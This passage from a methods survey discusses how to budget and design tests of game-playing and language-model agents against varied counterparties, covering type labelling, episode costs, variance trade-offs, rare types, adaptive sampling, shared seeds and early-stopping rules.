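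The persuasion result is also hard to interpret because the better-informed version used a different method to write its messages and make purchases. When the extra information could change only the choice of strategy, the estimated effect of that information was negative. Both versions were built around the opponent's profile, so the experiment can't show whether knowing the profile is useful.

### Types assigned before or after a game

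Unlike the preset types in TERMS-Bench, GLEE's labels are based on games already played, so they partly reflect how the focal agent behaved. For example, an opponent that reciprocates will look collaborative after playing a generous agent and hardline after playing a stubborn one. The stubborn agent will then appear to have been unlucky in its opponent, even though its own behaviour made the opponent play that way.

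This may have affected the GLEE figures. The team's own agents were assertive in 82.4% of negotiation games, and some opponents classed as hardliners may have been reacting to that assertiveness. A tester can't safely compare two agents' scores "against hardliners" if the agents played different opponents and the labels come from those games. In the live experiment, the team reduced a related problem by using only what the opponent had done before the agent's response.

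Types set in advance avoid this confusion, and a tester can give every focal agent the same opponents. But they include only behaviour the designers thought of, and they don't show how common each type is. Recorded games are more useful for discovering unexpected behaviour and estimating how often it occurs.

Testers can check the labelling rules by applying them to scripted opponents whose types they know. If the same script receives the label "collaborative" with one focal agent and "hardline" with another, the labels depend too much on the focal agent. If the rules pass this check, testers can use recorded games to estimate how common each type is and weight the scores an agent earns against each script by those estimates.

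## What the tests cost and how much they cover

A tester with a fixed number of episodes has to divide them among counterparties, conditions and repetitions of the same match-up. Eight tests divided their episodes as follows.

| Test | Source of counterparties | Number of types | Conditions | Episodes per agent | Held out from developers | Form of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's second contest | Other entrants' programs | 63 | One game, random match lengths | 315 | Rivals' entries | One score per program |
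| Rock-paper-scissors bots | Two programming competitions | 43 | One game | 43,000 for each bot | Ten bots, in a separate check | One score per bot, plus return and exploitability |
| Overcooked unit tests | Imitators of people and hand-written planners | 20 | Four kitchens | 50 attempts per unit test | All 20 partners | Scores for three kinds of test, plus average reward |
| Melting Pot contest | Bots trained by reinforcement learning | 51 scenarios | Four games | 4,080 for most finalists | All 51 scenarios, though teams saw their scores on 12 | One score per scenario, later seven inferred abilities and a base rate |
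| Concordia Contest | Language-model characters | 14 scenarios | Five settings | At least 14 | Scenarios and characters | Rankings and inferred abilities |
| TERMS-Bench | A program with fixed rules | 6 families | Three regimes, two roles, two opening orders | 1,800 | Nothing | Several measures per family and regime |
| Agent Island | Current language models | 49 | One game | 143 on average | Nothing | One skill estimate |
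| Eurogame arena | Current language models | 12 | Ten games, three seats | 120 | Nothing | One score per game |

The numbers of types are not strictly comparable because the tests define a type differently. Each TERMS-Bench family includes counterparties with many different price limits and levels of urgency, while a Melting Pot scenario is one mixture of bots in one game. Still, the tests differ more in how often they repeat a match-up than in how many types they include. Each pair of rock-paper-scissors bots played 1,000 episodes, and each pair in Axelrod's contest played five matches.

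### Counting the match-ups

A group of *n* agents forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. Adding each agent's match against its own copy brings the total to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 946 for the 43 bots. For groups of *k* different agents, the number is

*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)

where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If the same agent can appear more than once in a group, the formula is the same with *n* + *k* − 1 in place of *n*.

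| Match-up | Each agent at most once | Repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 43 agents | 903 | 946 |
| Groups of three from 12 | 220 | 364 |
| Groups of eight from 12 | 495 | 75,582 |
| Groups of seven from 49 | 85,900,584 | 202,927,725 |

Agent Island draws seven different models from 49, so its 999 games covered about one in 86,000 of the possible line-ups. The Eurogame arena played 48 matches of each game, so it covered at most 48 of the 220 possible trios. On average, each pair of participants met about twice in each game. This is enough to estimate how well a participant does against the whole pool, but not against a particular rival.

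A developer interested in only one agent needs only that agent's row of the table. For a new rock-paper-scissors agent, that means 43 pairings instead of the 946 in the full table. Methods such as Nash averaging and alpha-Rank require the full table because they use the results of every agent against every other.

### What an episode costs

Simple programs take little computing time. In the original rock-paper-scissors competitions, a match of 1,000 throws had to finish within a second. At one second per episode, running 1,000 episodes for each of the 946 pairings would take 11 days on a single processor.

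Finding each bot's worst opponent takes more computation. To do this, Lanctot and colleagues trained learning opponents in 344 runs, eight for each bot, and each run took millions of episodes. This is partly why they relied on the existing bots for most of their analysis.

Language models cost far more per episode. *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for a cooking game in which one model controls both cooks. The game has no independent second agent, but its costs are a rough guide to those of a two-player episode. With every model set to low reasoning effort, costs ranged from $0.30 for Qwen3.8-27B to $5.41 for GPT-6 Astra. Each decision requires a new call to the model, which repeats about 3,600 words of instructions.

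A full table for 43 agents would require 189,200 episodes (946 pairings × 4 conditions × 50 repetitions) and cost about $57,000 at the lower price or just over $1 million at the higher one. A single agent's row would require 8,600 episodes and cost between about $2,600 and $46,500.

Building new test conditions also costs money. Jiao and colleagues used coding agents to build their kitchens, and each kitchen took a median of $11.65 in model fees and 1.2 hours of a person's time. The fees for one kitchen would pay for two episodes with GPT-6 Astra or 39 with Qwen3.8-27B.

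Because of such costs, some researchers run each test only once. *RestoreBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair simulations of power networks, ran 1,932 episodes for $977.86, or about 51 cents each, and spent the money on more models, networks and scenarios instead of repeating runs. *DuoCook* also ran each model once per kitchen and condition.

### More counterparties or more repetitions?

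Spreading episodes over more counterparties is usually the better choice if the goal is an average for a wider population. Suppose a tester draws *J* counterparties at random and plays *K* episodes with each. The variance of the agent's average score is

*s*ₒ²/*J* + *s*ₑ²/(*JK*)

Here *s*ₒ is the standard deviation of the agent's true average score across counterparties, and *s*ₑ is the standard deviation of its score across episodes with the same counterparty. The first term is the error from testing against only some of the possible counterparties. The second is the error from luck within episodes, which shrinks as the total number of episodes, *JK*, grows. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

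More repetitions can't reduce the first term, because *K* doesn't appear in it. In an example with scores between 0 and 1, *s*ₒ is 0.2, *s*ₑ is 0.4 and the budget is 1,000 episodes.

| Counterparties | Episodes with each | Variance from counterparties | Variance from episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.00800 | 0.00016 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.00200 | 0.00016 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.00080 | 0.00016 | 0.031 |
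| 200 | 5 | 0.00020 | 0.00016 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00016 | 0.014 |

With five counterparties, running 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.0903 to 0.0895. Spreading the original 1,000 episodes across 50 counterparties would lower it to 0.031.

The more expensive counterparties are to make, the more episodes it makes sense to run with each. If making one costs as much as running *r* episodes, running about (*s*ₑ/*s*ₒ)√*r* episodes with each gives the most precise average for the money. In the example, *s*ₑ/*s*ₒ is 2, so if making a counterparty costs as much as running 100 episodes, this works out to about 20 episodes each. A small pilot test can give rough estimates of the two standard deviations.

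A profile that shows the score with each counterparty also requires repeated episodes. After 20 episodes with one counterparty, the standard error of that score is 0.4/√20, or 0.089, which is too large to detect small differences. A tester can often avoid this problem by grouping counterparties into types and drawing many members of each type. TERMS-Bench does this within its families by drawing new hidden values for each episode.

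### When the counterparties aren't a random sample

The formula assumes that the tester draws counterparties independently and at random from the population the agent will meet. None of the eight tests meets this assumption. Axelrod's population was whatever people submitted, and the Melting Pot designers wrote the behaviours they could think of.

The formula understates the standard error when counterparties are similar. If a panel of 50 consists of ten copies each of five programs, its standard error is 0.090, the same as for five programs, but the formula gives 0.031 with *J* = 50. Hand-picking counterparties can also bias the average. If the designers include too many exploiters, adding more counterparties chosen the same way will reduce the standard error without removing the bias.

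If the tester only wants to know how an agent does against the 43 bots, the first term disappears because the bots are no longer a sample, and the only remaining error comes from episodes. Running 1,000 episodes per pairing therefore measures performance against those bots very precisely, but it doesn't help predict performance against a bot outside the set.

Leaving some agents out of a panel is one way to test how much can be learned from it about other counterparties. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on games among 30 of the bots and had it predict each bot's next move. It was right 69.1% of the time in games between those bots and 55.7% in games between held-out bots, compared with about 33% by guessing. They repeated this with ten different splits. The held-out bots evidently had a lot in common with the 30, but the drop in accuracy shows that they also did things the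 network hadn't learned.

A diverse panel of counterparties can work better than a narrow one. In experiments by Garnelo and colleagues, 90 populations of agents played against one set of evaluators with diverse strategies and another with similar ones. The diverse set gave a better estimate of the populations' true performance, and its advantage seemed to grow as the games became more complex. Where the equilibrium strategies were known, "true performance" meant performance against those strategies. This is good evidence for using a diverse panel to test how agents cope with strong play. It is weaker evidence for using one to estimate average performance against ordinary counterparties, because a panel chosen for diversity will usually contain more unusual agents than the tested agent will meet.

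### Rare types

Random sampling easily misses rare types. If a type makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance of missing it in *n* random draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of drawing the type, *n* must be large enough to make this 0.05 or less.

| Share of the population | Draws needed for a 95% chance of meeting the type |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

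A panel of 50 random counterparties has a 64% chance of including a type that makes up 2% of the population, compared with 10% for a panel of five. Playing more episodes with the same panel doesn't raise these chances.

A single encounter with the type is also too little to measure how the agent deals with it. A tester would need more than 450 draws for a 95% chance of meeting five members of the type. Even then, a failure with the rare type could be hard to see in the average score. If an agent scores 0.8 with everyone else and 0 with the rare type, its average falls by only 0.016, about half the standard error of a test with 50 counterparties and 20 episodes each.

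Testers need far fewer episodes if they build the rare type deliberately, test it separately and give its score a weight of 2% in the average. One hundred episodes with that type would give a standard error of 0.04 for its score, which testers could report on its own. Testers still need random draws or recorded games to discover types that nobody has thought of.

### Adaptive sampling

If one agent wins nearly every episode, a few episodes are enough to show which is better, but two evenly matched agents may need thousands. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland et al., 2019) presents a procedure that decides which match-up to play next based on the results so far.

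The four-step procedure is designed for alpha-Rank with a very high value of α, where only the direction of a payoff difference matters.

1. List every comparison between two cells of the payoff table that differ in one player's choice of agent.
2. Play an episode of a cell that appears in an unresolved comparison, and update that cell's average.
3. Calculate a confidence interval for each average. When the intervals of two cells no longer overlap, remove that comparison from the list.
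4. Stop when the list is empty.

The number of episodes depends mainly on the closest comparison. For comparison, Rowland and colleagues also calculated how many episodes are enough if every cell gets the same number. If payoffs run from −1 to 1 and every difference is at least Δ, all the comparisons will be right with a probability of at least 1 − δ when each cell gets more than

(8/Δ²) × ln(2*CP*/δ)

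episodes, where *C* is the number of cells, *P* is the number of players and ln is the natural logarithm. With ten agents in a two-player game, there are 100 cells. For differences of at least 0.1 and a 90% chance of getting every comparison right, this gives about 6,600 episodes per cell. For differences of 0.05, it gives about 26,500. The adaptive procedure doesn't need to know the smallest difference in advance, and it can stop playing the easy match-ups early.

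Rowland and colleagues simulated games by drawing winners at random from known payoff tables, so they could count the mistakes. In small random games, a version with looser confidence intervals needed roughly a tenth as many episodes as the stricter versions and still made few errors, but these games were easier to resolve because they excluded very close match-ups.

A set of ten soccer-playing agents was harder, with 900 comparisons to resolve. The stricter versions of the procedure used all 100,000 episodes allowed. When required to reach high confidence, three versions used most of those episodes on very few cells and got many of the other comparisons wrong. Accepting a higher chance of error in each comparison reduced the total number of errors, because the procedure could move on to other comparisons sooner.

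An exact tie between two expected payoffs can keep the procedure running forever, since no number of episodes will show which is higher. Copies of the same agent have the same expected payoff against every opponent, so a population with duplicates needs a different stopping rule. A tester could limit the number of episodes or treat differences below a certain size as ties.

Adaptive sampling also produces a poor profile. It stops playing match-ups with large differences early, so their scores remain imprecise. A developer who wants to know whether an agent loses by 0.3 or 0.6 to a certain type would have to play more episodes of that match-up.

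### A small comparison pool inside a larger one

Testers can also rank only some of the agents while using all of them as counterparties. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) did this with 63 programs from the 2015 to 2018 Automated Negotiating Agents Competitions and one of its own, HerbT+. Each negotiation had three participants and could last 180 rounds, so running every combination was impractical. The paper compared HerbT+ with 15 leading programs and ran only the negotiations that included at least one of these 16.

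The method avoids only about two-fifths of the negotiations in each of the seven sets of issues and payoffs, which the researchers call domains. The 64 programs can form 41,664 groups of three different programs, and the 24,368 groups that include at least one of the 16 must still be tested. A tester who needed to run fewer negotiations could test each of the 16 against a random sample of the possible pairs of opponents.

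The 16 programs in the comparison pool had all done well in earlier contests. A program that had done badly in those contests but suited the new domains would not appear in the ranking. Its results also couldn't be added fairly afterwards, because it had played only in groups that included at least one of the 16. Some scores were also missing, including those of eight of the 16 programs in one domain.

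Using many counterparties didn't remove the need to vary the conditions. HerbT+ produced the highest average payoff for all participants in six of the seven domains, all except the one where payoffs didn't shrink as the negotiation went on. Stern and colleagues then reran four domains with different rates of shrinkage, including none. HerbT+ came first in all 16 combinations of domain and rate where payoffs shrank, but in none of the four where they didn't. A test in which payoffs always shrank would have missed this weakness, even with 63 opponents.

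Testing agents against only Axelrod's five representative entries reduces the number of counterparties instead of the number of agents being ranked, but it may miss kinds of counterparty that those five don't represent.

### Shared seeds

A *seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused seeds to give every focal agent the same episodes. The seeds also fixed the program's later random draws.

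Shared seeds make comparisons more precise at no extra cost. The variance of the difference between two agents' averages is

variance of A's average + variance of B's average − 2 × covariance

The *covariance* is positive when the two agents tend to do well in the same episodes. If each average has a standard error of 0.031 and the two are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.044. If shared seeds produce a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.020. Without shared seeds, the tester would need five times as many counterparties and episodes for the same precision.

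When agents are tested on the same random draws, an unrepresentative set of draws can skew all their results, as may have happened in the TERMS-Bench comparison of informative and neutral messages. Repeating part of the test with new seeds would help reveal this.

Fixing the random seed also helps less as an episode continues, because the counterparty responds differently to different agents. When the counterparty is a language model on a company's server, the tester may not be able to fix the model's random choices at all.

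### Stopping early

A tester may be able to stop early if the results clearly favour one agent. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) tests a rule for deciding when a partial evaluation is enough. The paper applies the rule to benchmarks of ordinary tasks, not to tests with different counterparties, but the same approach could work with counterparty types in place of groups of tasks.

Before the test, the tester chooses how much better the new agent must be and how much of the test to run before deciding. The tester then applies a rule with two checks.

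1. *Coverage.* The completed tasks must include enough from every group. If 100 tasks come from groups of 50, 30 and 20, a test that stops after 20 tasks must include at least 10, 6 and 4 from them.
2. *Uncertainty.* For each completed task, subtract the old agent's score from the new agent's. Draw a new sample of the same size from these differences, allowing repeats, and calculate its average. Do this many times. If no more than 5% of the averages fall on the other side of the required improvement, report a decision. Otherwise, leave the comparison unresolved or run more tasks.

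Huang and Shen replayed the published results of completed benchmarks as if the tests had stopped earlier. They considered a partial test sufficient if wrong decisions and gaps in coverage were each at most 5% and no more than 25% of comparisons remained unresolved. The table shows how much of each benchmark was needed to meet these limits when the new agent only had to score higher than the old one.

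| Benchmark | Type of task | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Using apps | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 20% |
| tau-bench | Conversations with users | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repairing software | More than 95% |

The two software benchmarks needed more tasks mainly because the rule left too many comparisons undecided. After a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, errors were already rare, but 56% of the comparisons were still undecided. A quarter of the tasks was enough for tau-bench, but it may not be enough for a new test. The tau-bench figure is also uncertain because it comes from only four systems.

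Running the cheapest tasks first was a bad way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but they never provided all the required coverage. When the new agent had to be better by more than 5 percentage points, forcing a decision from those tasks wrongly rejected it in four of the five cases where it met that threshold.

Counterparties that take longer to test could be underrepresented in the results. A negotiation with an agreeable buyer may end in two rounds, while one with a stubborn buyer may take ten. If a tester starts many negotiations at once and stops when the money or time runs out, the finished ones will include too many agreeable buyers. Fixing the order of negotiations in advance and requiring a minimum number of completed ones with each type of buyer would reduce this bias.

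The replays also don't justify checking the results after every episode and stopping as soon as they look decisive. Each check is another chance for luck to produce a clear lead, so the overall error rate can rise well above 5%. Huang and Shen say that repeated checks during a live test would need a statistical method designed for them. Their rule also tests only whether one agent is better than another on average, so a test that stops once that is settled may include very few episodes with the counterparties that cause the most trouble.
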